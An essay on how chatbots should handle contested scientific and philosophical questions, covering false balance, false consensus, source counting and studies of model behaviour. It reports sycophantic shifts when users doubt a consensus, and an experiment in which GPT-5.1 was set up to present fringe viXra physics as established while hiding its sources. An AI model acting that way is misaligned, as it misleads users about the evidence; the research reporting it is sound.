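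Telling the model a question's type helped under every marker, but some of that help is unsurprising, because telling a model that a question involves "conflicting opinions" nearly tells it what the marker checks for.

CONFLICTS also prescribes the same neutral summary whether experts are evenly divided or almost unanimous, a gap that matters more for contested sources. An answer with one sentence for each side could pass even if one side had hardly any support.

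### Five duties

Journalists call the missing element weight-of-evidence reporting. As *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes it, reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience, while still reporting the other views.

On a contested question, a chatbot should do the same. It should say that there is a dispute, attribute each position to the people who hold it, show how much support each has, give their grounds, and state what both sides accept. An answer about who owns the disputed dam might read:

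> Both countries claim the dam. Country A relies on a 1921 treaty, while country B argues that the river has moved since then and that the border moved with it. Most specialists in boundary law who have written about the case favour A, but no court has ruled. Both governments accept that A built the dam and that B has run it since 1974.

Without the lawyers' view, the two claims would look equally strong. The answer also includes the treaty and the river so that the reader doesn't have to take the lawyers' word for it. The last sentence keeps the dispute from looking bigger than it is. For a user who wants a short answer, one sentence could still cover most of this: "Most boundary lawyers say it belongs to A, but B disputes that and no court has ruled."

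Giving the reasons behind each view can also show that people disagree about something other than the question asked. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) used the published votes of a panel of leading American economists. In one vote, 86 per cent agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off, and 4 per cent disagreed. But one dissenter called it "probably a good policy" and objected that some people would lose by it. A reader who saw only the percentages would have assumed that this economist opposed the policy.

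### Counting pages, experts and evidence

To give competing views due weight, a model needs a way to measure how much support each one has. It can count the sources on each side, look at how expert opinion divides, or assess the evidence directly.

Counting sources is the easiest and least reliable of these. Suppose a user asks whether the dam has cracked. Five pages say yes and two say no. Suppose also that each independent source multiplies the odds by three in favour of what it says, and that the odds were even to begin with. With *s* independent sources for the claim and *o* against it, the odds in favour are

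odds = 3ˢ / 3ᵒ

Counting every page as a separate source gives odds of 3⁵/3² = 27, or 27 to 1 that the dam has cracked. But if the five pages that say it cracked all copied a single news story, they count as one source, and the odds become 3/3² = 1/3, or 3 to 1 against.

| Independent reports behind the five pages | Odds that the dam has cracked | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 to 1 in favour | 96% |
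| 3 | 3 to 1 in favour | 75% |
| 2 | even | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 against | 25% |

A model will often be unsure whether pages are copies, but it can account for both possibilities. The factor of three corresponds to sources that are right 75 per cent of the time. If the five pages are independent, the chance of this exact pattern of answers is about 1.5 per cent if the dam has cracked and 0.05 per cent if it hasn't. If they are copies, the chances are 4.7 and 14.1 per cent. A model that initially assigns copying a 50 per cent probability should average the chances for the two cases, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 against a crack. The result is close to the bottom row because five matching pages are evidence of copying.

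Real sources don't all deserve the same factor of three. An inspector's report should count for more than a blog, and the two pages denying the crack might themselves share a source. The model can't infer much from the number of pages until it knows where their information came from. Shared phrases, shared mistakes and links to the same report can suggest a common source.

Counting experts instead of sources avoids some double counting, because a hundred websites quoting one engineer still give only one engineer's opinion. Experts can also depend on each other, for example if they all rely on the same survey of a dam, though their agreement means more if they have checked the survey themselves. The count also depends on who qualifies as an expert. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the scientific consensus on climate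 change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

Expert opinion is valuable because of the evidence behind it. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, says that a student's experiment can disprove a Nobel laureate's hypothesis, and that scientific consensus comes from the strength of the evidence. People can sometimes judge that evidence without knowing who is on which side. *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*, a Shaping Tomorrow's World article by one of the researchers involved, describes a study that took typical claims by people who reject the climate consensus and rewrote them as claims about invented economic or population trends. Economists and statisticians who didn't know where the claims came from found them misleading and inconsistent with the data.

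A chatbot could use the same method and assess an argument with the names removed. Germani and Spitale found that models rated identical statements differently depending on the supposed author, and removing the names would also guard against that. The method works best for claims about a particular set of data, but many disputes require background knowledge that a few pages won't supply.

The three measures can conflict. Suppose hundreds of online shops say that a supplement prevents colds, most doctors doubt it, and a large new trial finds that it works. The shops' pages should count for almost nothing. The doctors' doubts reflect years of earlier research, but many doctors may not have read the new trial. A good answer would say that most doctors have doubted the supplement, that a large trial has now found a benefit, and that nobody has repeated the trial yet.

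Expert opinion is usually the best starting point, because a user can check it more easily than a model's own reading of the research. When the model's reading differs from expert opinion, the answer should include the disagreement and the reasons for it, instead of adjusting how much space each side gets without telling the user.

### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two views as comparably credible when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Koehler tested whether it is harmless when people are also told how many experts are on each side. Each of 393 people in the United States saw one of four economic statements, with the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw a short comment from one economist on each side.

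Two of the statements had strong support. For instance, 93 per cent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. For these two statements, people who read the pair of comments perceived clearly less agreement among the economists, even though they also saw the exact figures. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements that divided the panel. The order in which people saw the figures and comments had no significant effect on how much agreement they perceived.

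Imundo (2021) found a similar effect in experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. But reminding readers of the broader consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers, according to Northwestern University (2022), where Imundo's co-author David Rapp is a professor.

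Putting more people on the better-supported side of a debate seems to be a poor substitute for saying which side is better supported. Schmid and colleagues showed 887 people, nearly all students in Germany, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five supporters and one opponent. The debate made viewers less favourable to the vaccine, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the five-to-one version reduced this effect. In the two larger experiments, at least 80 per cent of viewers remembered how many supporters there were, so a failure to notice the imbalance doesn't explain the result.

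A short explanation of false balance before the debate slightly reduced the damage, but in the last experiment it had no clear effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. A rebuttal from one of the supporters also helped.

Readers therefore may not work out the balance for themselves, so a chatbot that cites five studies for a claim and one against it should state the balance in words. Koehler's results also suggest that when experts strongly agree, the answer should start with the agreed view and give the minority view a clause, with the reason most experts reject it, instead of a paragraph. None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

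Telling people about a consensus may not change what they believe. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, studies from the 2010s found that the public put agreement among climate scientists at 57 to 67 per cent, when it was actually about 97 per cent. Some researchers think that correcting this estimate leads people to change their other views about the climate. But *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* disputes the evidence from a prominent experiment and cites others in which consensus messages had no effect, or backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. This matters much less for chatbots than for campaigners, because a chatbot's answer succeeds if it gives readers an accurate picture of expert opinion, even if they then disagree with the experts.

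### False consensus

The opposite fault is false consensus, or presenting an unresolved dispute as settled. On Koehler's economics panel, 38 per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably hurt the job prospects of people with few skills, 36 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent were uncertain. A chatbot would have been wrong to report a consensus either way. It could easily have done so if its search had returned only the comment of one panel member, who wrote that the evidence "pretty decisively" showed no effect on employment.

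Koehler's experiments with films show that the choice of quotations can distort people's impressions of how much critics agree, even when people also see the figures. He gave everyone the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews for ten films. Compared with people who saw only these numbers, those who also read the most positive and the most negative review of each film thought the critics agreed less, while those who also read two typical reviews of each film thought the critics agreed more.

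A chatbot can also create a false consensus by overstating what experts agree on. Nearly all the economists thought a carbon tax would be cheaper than fuel-economy rules, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them wanted a carbon tax or agreed on how high it should be. An answer should state the claim that experts agree on, in terms close to the ones they used.

An answer can mislead by making a well-supported claim look doubtful (false balance) or by hiding a good reason for doubt (false consensus). Which does more harm depends on the question. A patient might refuse a useful vaccine because of false balance, or accept a risky operation because the answer didn't mention that surgeons disagree about it. Developers who penalise only one fault will probably get more of the other, so they need to test for both.

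### The objection that neutrality is impossible

Any answer has to choose which sources to rely on. The sample answer about the dam relied on specialists in boundary law, which helped country A, but relying on the people who live beside the dam might have helped country B.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that, on political questions, a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares.

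People also perceive bias in the same source very differently. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18 per cent thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41 per cent saw a right-wing bias and 9 per cent a left-wing one, while among right-wing respondents, 50 per cent saw a left-wing bias and 14 per cent a right-wing one. A chatbot that tried to satisfy everyone would fail, and similar numbers of complaints from both sides wouldn't show that it was neutral.

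This objection is right about neutrality of effect, which the philosopher John Rawls distinguished from neutrality of procedure and of aim. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that he considered it impossible. An accurate report on the economists will help supporters of a carbon tax, and a model that had to avoid helping anyone would have to hide the result.

A balanced answer can still aim for neutrality of procedure by applying the same standards to both sides. A developer can test for this, without deciding who owns the dam, by swapping the sides. If the treaty and most of the lawyers had favoured B, the model should have written the same answer with the names reversed. It has taken a side if it would have added doubts about the lawyers that it didn't raise when they backed A.

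Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up either. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of them concern single answers:

- The model can refuse to answer. This treats all views alike but leaves the user with nothing, and could do harm if, for example, members of a minority are asking about their rights.
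- It can give related information without answering the question. Even this can seem to take a side, since stating what share of a budget currently goes to schools may look like approval of that share.
- It can present all reasonable views. This informs the user best, but it can become long and can slide into false balance.
- It can answer and label its own bias. This is honest, but the biased answer may still influence the reader.

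The five duties come closest to presenting all reasonable views, and the duty to weight those views is meant to prevent false balance. That duty doesn't settle who decides which views are reasonable or which experts count. No procedure can remove that choice, but an answer can make it visible. If a model writes "Most specialists in boundary law favour A" rather than "Experts favour A", readers can see whose opinion it used and can object.

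### The objection that reporting views is an evasion

Some critics would instead complain that a user who asks whether the dam has cracked wants to know the dam's condition, and that an answer about who believes what may only protect the chatbot from being wrong.

Many questions call for an answer rather than a summary of views. If a page is outdated or false, the model should give the correct answer instead of writing "some sources say." Even on a disputed question, an accurate summary can mislead. If five pages share one source, "Five pages say the dam has cracked and two say it has not" wrongly suggests that a crack is likely. A better answer would be "Probably not. The five reports of a crack all repeat one article, and two independent sources contradict it." This answer commits to a conclusion and still tells the reader where the claims come from.

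Attribution can be defended because it often tells readers something true that they couldn't easily find out themselves. A model may be unable to settle a question of boundary law, but it can establish that most specialists favour A and that no court has ruled. Readers can check both statements more easily than an unexplained verdict from the model. If millions of people ask the same chatbot, one mistaken verdict will reach a large share of them.

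The two aims are compatible because an answer can report the positions and then say which one the evidence favours and how strongly, as long as readers can tell the report from the model's own judgment. Wikipedia's ban on original research bars its editors from adding such a judgment, but a chatbot can add one. The case for doing so depends on how good the chatbot's judgment is. If the claims it calls "probable" usually turn out to be true, omitting its judgments deprives readers of useful information. If those claims are often wrong on a particular kind of question, it should offer fewer judgments of its own on such questions and rely more on claims it can attribute to sources.

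## Answering contested scientific questions

How a chatbot should answer a disputed scientific question depends on who disagrees and about what. Almost all climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, so the dispute is mostly political and a chatbot should answer the question plainly. Researchers do disagree about where COVID-19 came from, because evidence that could settle the question is missing. A chatbot should say which origin is more likely and why doubt remains. Some researchers call integrated information theory, which tries to explain consciousness, "pseudoscience", and a chatbot should attribute that charge to them.

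### Which science Wikipedia's editors fight over

Disputes between Wikipedia editors are a poor guide to how uncertain the science is. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) counted a dispute over a scientific paper when two or more editors added or removed it at least three times within seven days. Only 33 of the first 100 candidates they checked by hand were real disputes, mainly because the underlying records were faulty. After they filtered out the faulty records, 88 of another 100 were real. The filtered data contained 2,221 disputes over 3,514 papers, or about 0.3 per cent of the papers in their comparison.

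Political science, medicine, history, geography and sociology had the most disputes, and mathematics and engineering had the fewest. Medicine probably ranks high in large part because Wikipedia cites so many medical papers. Once the researchers allowed for a paper's age, citations and other features, the odds of a dispute were three times as high in political science as in engineering, but not reliably higher in medicine.

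The most disputed paper was a 2019 genetic study of ancestry and choice of partner in Latin America, with 11 disputes. Editors cited it in arguments about the racial make-up of national populations. Articles with fierce edit wars didn't necessarily have many disputes over papers. "Jesus" has a controversy score *M* of more than eight million, but Yang and colleagues found only five such disputes there.

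They also conclude that editors are more likely to fight over papers that anyone can read for free. Their model gives these papers 2.4 times the odds of a dispute, but that figure applies only to a paper one month old. At an age of *t* months, the odds ratio is

OR(*t*) = exp(0.891 − 0.212 ln *t*)

This falls to 1.44 after a year, 1.02 after five years, and below 1 after about five and a half, so the effect is confined to recent papers.

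An older study, *Content Volatility of Scientific Topics in Wikipedia* (Wilson and Likens, 2015), compared whole articles. It counted edits from June 2003 to July 2012 on three subjects that Wilson and Likens considered politically controversial and four they did not. Likens, an acid rain specialist, had noticed that other editors kept undoing corrections to the acid rain article. The table's last column shows edits divided by views.

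| Article | Edits per day | Words changed on days with edits | Views per day | Edits per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 1.9 | 111 | 15,549 | 0.12 |
| Evolution | 1.3 | 142 | 6,260 | 0.21 |
| Acid rain | 0.5 | 36 | 2,954 | 0.17 |
| General relativity | 0.4 | 20 | 2,060 | 0.19 |
| Continental drift | 0.3 | 24 | 1,335 | 0.22 |
| Heliocentrism | 0.3 | 25 | 1,026 | 0.29 |
| Standard model of physics | 0.2 | 9 | 1,202 | 0.17 |

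The controversial articles changed more often and by more words, but they also had many more readers. "Global warming" had the fewest edits relative to its readership. The last column is rough because the view counts begin only in 2008 and the edit figures are geometric means. Even so, frequent editing seems to reflect public attention at least as much as disagreement.

Some changes were obvious vandalism, such as a claim that research "on elfs" continued, which stayed in the acid rain article for over seven hours. Others were harder to notice, such as an edit that briefly reversed a passage to say that acid rain directly harms human health.

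### Human-caused warming

"Global warming" is one of the most fought-over articles on Wikipedia, but the edit wars don't seem to have pulled its coverage far from the science. *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9* cites a case study that found the site's treatment of climate science tends to follow the scientific consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in 2021. If a user asks whether people are causing global warming, a good answer would be:

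> Yes, human activity, mainly burning fossil fuels, has caused essentially all the warming since the late nineteenth century. The IPCC estimates that people had warmed the planet by about 1.07 °C by the 2010s, and the measured warming was 1.06 °C. The sun can't explain the warming, because its output hasn't risen since the 1980s, while temperatures have. Scientists are less sure how much warming is still to come. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually add 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

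The answer leaves out the disagreement, because the user asked about the climate and the objection has almost no support among specialists. It does cover the sun, because that is a common alternative explanation the reader may have heard. If the user had asked why people argue about warming, the answer should have described the objectors and their reasons.

It also gives a different level of confidence for each claim. "Climate science is settled" would be too broad, because estimates of future warming vary widely. Sceptics are right to point that out, but it gives no reason to doubt the cause of the warming so far.

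### When the user doubts the consensus

People often reveal an opinion when they ask about contested scientific subjects, and a sycophantic model might respond with false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution with three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each question either gave no sign of the user's attitude or expressed concern, mild doubt or strong doubt. Some questions were about a fact, and others presented a common myth that the model should correct.

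Cheon reports 135,000 responses, but the paper's breakdown (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500. Another model graded the responses, and its grades showed almost no false balance at any level of doubt. Because those grades hardly varied, Cheon relied mainly on counting phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides as equal.

On climate change, Llama asserted the consensus nearly three times as often when the user expressed strong doubt, at a rate of 0.185 compared with 0.066. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and Mistral's hardly changed. Llama's use of hedging and false-balance phrases also stayed about the same. A judge compared pairs of Llama's answers to the same question and found the answer to the doubting user more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs.

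When a user strongly doubted vaccines, Llama used fewer consensus phrases in correcting vaccine myths (a fall of 0.05), whereas it had used more in correcting climate myths (a rise of 0.13). Weaker corrections would be worrying on this subject, but the measure only counts phrases, so a reply that replaced "scientists agree" with an explanation of how a vaccine trial works would also score lower.

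In a longer test on climate change, the user's doubts grew over five turns into open conspiracy theory. Llama's average assertiveness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact became less assertive by 0.38 and its corrections of myths more assertive by 0.50. Qwen became less assertive overall, and Mistral became more so. Cheon used fairly few questions in this test, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

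Cheon also examined the models' internal activity. A simple classifier perfectly separated neutral prompts from strongly doubting ones in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72 per cent of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral looked steady only because it did not register the doubt. That is possible, but the classifier's confidence intervals are consistent with a test on only 50 prompts, and an attempt to show that the internal signal caused the behaviour was inconclusive.

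All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far smaller than those in today's leading chatbots, so the results are best treated as hypotheses to test. When a user doubts the consensus, a model should explain the reasons for it without changing its confidence, because the user's doubt is not evidence about the climate. Someone who doubts a consensus needs those reasons more than a firmer statement that it exists.

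### The origin of COVID-19

Experts lean towards a natural origin for COVID-19 but are not certain. In a survey published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, 168 specialists gave an average probability of 77 per cent to a natural origin and 21 per cent to a research accident. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not released records it had requested. US intelligence agencies were divided. In January 2025 the CIA moved towards a research-related origin, with low confidence.

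If a user asks where the virus came from, the answer might be:

> Nobody knows for certain how COVID-19 began, but it probably spread to people from animals. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wildlife, although no one has found an infected animal from that market. A minority of scientists and some intelligence agencies think a research accident is more likely, partly because a laboratory in the city studied related viruses. There is no public evidence that the laboratory had this virus before the outbreak. China has not released records that could help settle the question.

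The chatbot should call the animal origin probable, because giving no likelihood would be false balance and calling it established would be false consensus. If the chatbot gives the 77 per cent figure at all, it should report it as the specialists' estimate, since it is an average of their opinions and they may be wrong.

A chatbot should also ask what a user means by a "lab leak". The term could mean that a scientist caught a natural virus while collecting samples or working with it, or that researchers altered a virus that later escaped. Some people claim that China built the virus as a weapon. US intelligence agencies disagree about whether an accident started the pandemic, but they agree that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon. An answer that treats all of these claims as one theory will make an accident seem less plausible than it is, or make a weapon seem more plausible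 than it is.

Both sides have overstated their case in sources that a model may have read. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. One of them, Peter Daszak, had a relationship with the Wuhan Institute of Virology that the letter did not disclose, and critics say the letter discouraged other scientists from investigating a leak. In April 2025, the White House published a web page that presented a lab leak as the true origin. Wikipedia's editors have argued for years over whether to treat the lab-leak theory as a conspiracy theory or a minority scientific view.

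A statement with twenty-seven signatures was weak evidence so early in the outbreak, and a government web page that adds no new data is weak evidence too. A chatbot should report who made each statement and look for the evidence behind it.

### Summaries that claim too much

To answer an open question well, a model has to judge what the underlying studies establish, and models have tended to read too much into them. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result:

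- dropping the quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general
- changing "the treatment reduced pain" to "the treatment reduces pain"
- turning a finding into advice, such as "doctors should recommend the treatment"

Six of the ten models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. In summaries of full articles, the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times those of experts writing in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

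Asking for accuracy often made the summaries worse. The table shows what percentage of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 per cent of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

A claim broader than the study it summarises can still be true. Many treatments that reduced pain in a trial also reduce it in other patients, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified each generalisation. But someone who asks for a summary of one study needs to know whom it covered. "In a trial of 200 adults with migraine, the drug halved the number of attacks" is only ten words longer than "the drug halves migraine attacks". The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are from 2025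 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Combining several studies is harder than summarising one. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, a nonprofit organisation. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and judges how far to trust them. The models received the same studies as the reviewers, though often only the abstracts, and answered 284 questions about whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. They could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

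The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62.4 per cent of the time. It scored 92 per cent when every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' answer and 41 per cent when none did. All the models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, which they rarely chose. Telling them to grade the quality of each study didn't fix this.

One question was whether letting children stay in school with daily tests, instead of isolating for ten days, changed the rate of COVID-19 infection. The only study found a 4% lower rate of symptomatic infection with daily testing, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 25% lower to 22% higher. Many test results were also missing. The reviewers called the effect uncertain, but none of the 24 models did, and DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference.

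A chatbot should go from "the study found no difference" to "there is no difference" only when the study's range of plausible effects is narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters. For the school study, it could say, "One study found similar infection rates, but it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall."

The models came closer to the doctors than to the reviewers. Three clinicians who saw the same material each answered 20 questions, spending about ten minutes on each, and averaged about 72 per cent. With only 60 answers, their true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 83 per cent, a range that includes the best model's score. Cochrane's reviewers had far more time and often more of the data. A chatbot asked about a treatment should therefore look for a recent systematic review before combining the studies itself.

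### Is integrated information theory science?

Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work together as a unified whole, which it measures with a number called Φ (phi). In September 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter saying that the theory should be labelled pseudoscience (*Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Scientific American). Many of them later co-wrote *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the case in full.

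Critics of integrated information theory argue that the core claims of a scientific theory must be testable at least in principle. To calculate Φ for a brain, researchers would have to work out how every component at every scale of space and time affects every other, which the critics consider impossible. Researchers can calculate Φ exactly only for tiny idealised systems, such as small grids of logic gates. Under the theory, some of these grids are conscious even when they are doing nothing, and no observation could confirm or refute that. The critics add that experiments have tested side predictions that fit other theories equally well.

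The theory may be testable even if nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. Scientists often test a theory through its consequences without measuring its central quantity. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleagues list 16 published studies that they regard as tests of its core claims. In a large experiment published in 2025, supporters of this theory and of a rival agreed on predictions in advance, and the results challenged important parts of both. The theory therefore looks testable, unless its supporters can drop a failed prediction and keep the core.

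Adrien Doerig and colleagues raise a harder objection. Any network whose signals loop back, which can have a high Φ, has a counterpart without loops that behaves identically and has a Φ of zero. Scientists learn about other people's consciousness from what they say and do, and evidence of that kind could not show that one network was conscious and the other was not. The objection also applies to other theories that tie consciousness to a system's internal structure instead of its behaviour.

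Opinion in the field is divided. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* cites a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which almost half of consciousness scientists called the theory probably or definitely "promising". The article's author has criticised the theory but still considers it a leading one. Only 60 researchers replied to a later survey about the letter, of whom 8 per cent fully agreed with it and 20 per cent did not agree at all. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) argue in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* that the theory is legitimate science, although the evidence for it is weak so far.

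If a user asks whether the theory is pseudoscience, a chatbot could answer:

> Researchers disagree about whether integrated information theory is scientific. In 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling it pseudoscience, mainly because they think its central claim, that consciousness is integrated information, can't be tested. Its supporters say it makes predictions that experiments can check, and some scientists who doubt the theory still think it counts as science. Experiments have had mixed results, and the two sides disagree about whether the experiments test the central claim.

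The answer gives the objection because "pseudoscience" alone could mean that a theory is untestable, that it is false, or that its supporters are misleading people. A chatbot that adopted the label would endorse all three claims. Similarly, under Wikipedia's guideline on fringe theories, editors should not describe a theory with a substantial following as plainly pseudoscientific while academics are still seriously debating whether it is pseudoscience.

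The chatbot should also say that the charge applies only to the theory's core. The theory inspired a measure of brain complexity that doctors use to assess whether unresponsive patients are conscious. Klincewicz and colleagues accept that such work is science, and the measure could be useful even if the theory is wrong.

### When the setup decides the verdict

Other claims deserve a much firmer rejection, but the verdict may depend on which version of a chatbot someone uses. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to score a statement's support from scientific consensus, with 100 meaning full support. The statement was based on the work of Frank Salter, who argues that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests. It began with accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives, then claimed that migration erodes the benefits of solidarity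 within a population. Mainstream biologists reject this use of the ideas, since people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people from different groups.

In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the statement an average score of 75 when the researchers queried it through the API, the interface for programmers. Models from other companies averaged 15 to 45. All the models scored an accepted statement about natural selection near 100 and a discredited one about inheritance near 0, so general ignorance of biology doesn't explain Grok's high score.

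Three months later, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but only 5.5 on its website, where 13 of 15 answers were zero. These zeros followed the prompt, which asked for a single number and no explanation, and they were closer to the consensus than 75. Scarso and colleagues nevertheless see them as a breakdown because they came without reasons. The other two answers were 40 and 42, and in one of these runs the model answered 40 and then 0, which does suggest instability.

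The website had changed before. In October 2025 its scores for the same statement ranged from 10 to 92, and two weeks later they settled between 70 and 75 with no official explanation. Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 through the API later that month, so the website may have started sending questions to that version.

The researchers consider a refusal to give a score the most defensible response. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on its website, but gave a score of 25 every time through the API. A better response than either would say that natural selection can favour helping close relatives but that this doesn't extend to ethnic groups, and explain why, but the prompt ruled out such an answer. The study covers only one topic, so it can't show how common such differences between website and API are, but a developer who tests a model only through the API may miss what most users see.

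A more deliberate setup can make a model present fringe physics as established. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 ten papers on each of two subjects. The papers came from viXra, a website for work outside the scientific mainstream. They told the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists then marked its answers out of ten.

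On six questions about gravitational waves (ripples in space that detectors first picked up in 2015), ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version averaged 1.4. In the altered version's answers, the detectors had recorded real signals, but these were not ripples in space. The paper's non-physicist authors couldn't tell the wrong answers from the right ones without help.

The experiment combined the papers with instructions to hide the mainstream view, so it doesn't show what a model would do if it found the same papers in an ordinary search. Without those instructions, the model might have rejected the papers. The experiment does show how easily someone can build a misleading chatbot, since Collins and colleagues needed only about ten hours to choose each set of papers and a few more to set up the chatbot.

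The altered model was asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. It answered yes and credited the idea to "the literature", which was ten papers from viXra. It could have used the same sources without misleading anyone by answering, "Ten papers on viXra propose explanations, which most physicists don't accept."

### Wording a consensus that is moving

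A phrase such as "scientists believe" doesn't show when they believed it. This is a particular problem for language models because their training text can contain more old versions of a page than new ones. A dated claim, such as "In June 2025, a World Health Organization group favoured an animal origin", stays true even if the group changes its mind.

When a source changes its position, the answer should also say why. The CIA's January 2025 shift on the origin of COVID-19 came from reexamining existing intelligence, so it gave the public little new evidence. A newly released laboratory record would be a much better reason for a chatbot to change its answer.

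How far the wording should move depends on the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a chatbot starts with the specialists' average, 77 per cent for a natural origin and 21 per cent for a research accident. A record then appears that would be three times as likely to exist if there had been an accident. Leaving aside the remaining 2 per cent, the probability of an accident becomes

(3 × 0.21) / (3 × 0.21 + 0.77) = 0.45

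The chatbot should then stop saying "probably from animals" and say that an animal origin and a lab leak are about equally likely. It should not say that scientists now accept the lab leak.

MedEvidence contains a good example of a consensus that did move. One question asks whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The correct answer in the test is "no difference", from a review published in 2015. DeepSeek V3 replied that the effect was uncertain, because one of the three trials had found a benefit in some of its analyses, and the test marked this as wrong. In 2017 a longer follow-up of that trial and two new trials found that the device did reduce repeat strokes. A model that gave the "correct" answer today would be repeating an outdated conclusion. A better answer would be:

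> Yes, closing the hole in the heart helps some patients. A 2015 review found no clear difference, but trials published in 2017 found fewer repeat strokes when doctors closed it in carefully selected patients, mostly under 60, whose first stroke had no other known cause. Guidelines now support offering the procedure to some of these patients.

The earlier conclusion takes only a clause, but it helps a reader who has seen the older review understand why the two sources disagree.

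## Answering contested philosophical questions

New trials changed the advice on closing a hole in the heart, but no trial is likely to settle whether people have free will. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2015) argues that philosophers converge on the truth about their big questions less than researchers in the hard sciences do. Answers to philosophical questions can seldom be checked against an outcome, so neither a philosopher nor a model can build up a record of correct ones.

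Philosophers also disagree about what the questions mean. Two people arguing about free will may mean different things by "free", and each may think the other has changed the subject. A chatbot that accepts the user's wording can take a side before it discusses any evidence.

### What philosophers believe

The most complete record of philosophers' opinions is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in 2020. The table shows the percentage of 2020 respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view.

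| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59, libertarianism 19, no free will 11, other 11 |
| Morality | Realism 62, anti-realism 26, other 12 |
| Mind | Physicalism 52, non-physicalism 32, other 16 |
| God | Atheism 67, theism 19, other 14 |

Determinism is the idea that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could be free even if determinism is true. Libertarians (the term isn't political here) think people have free will, which rules out determinism. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Physicalists hold that the mind is entirely physical.

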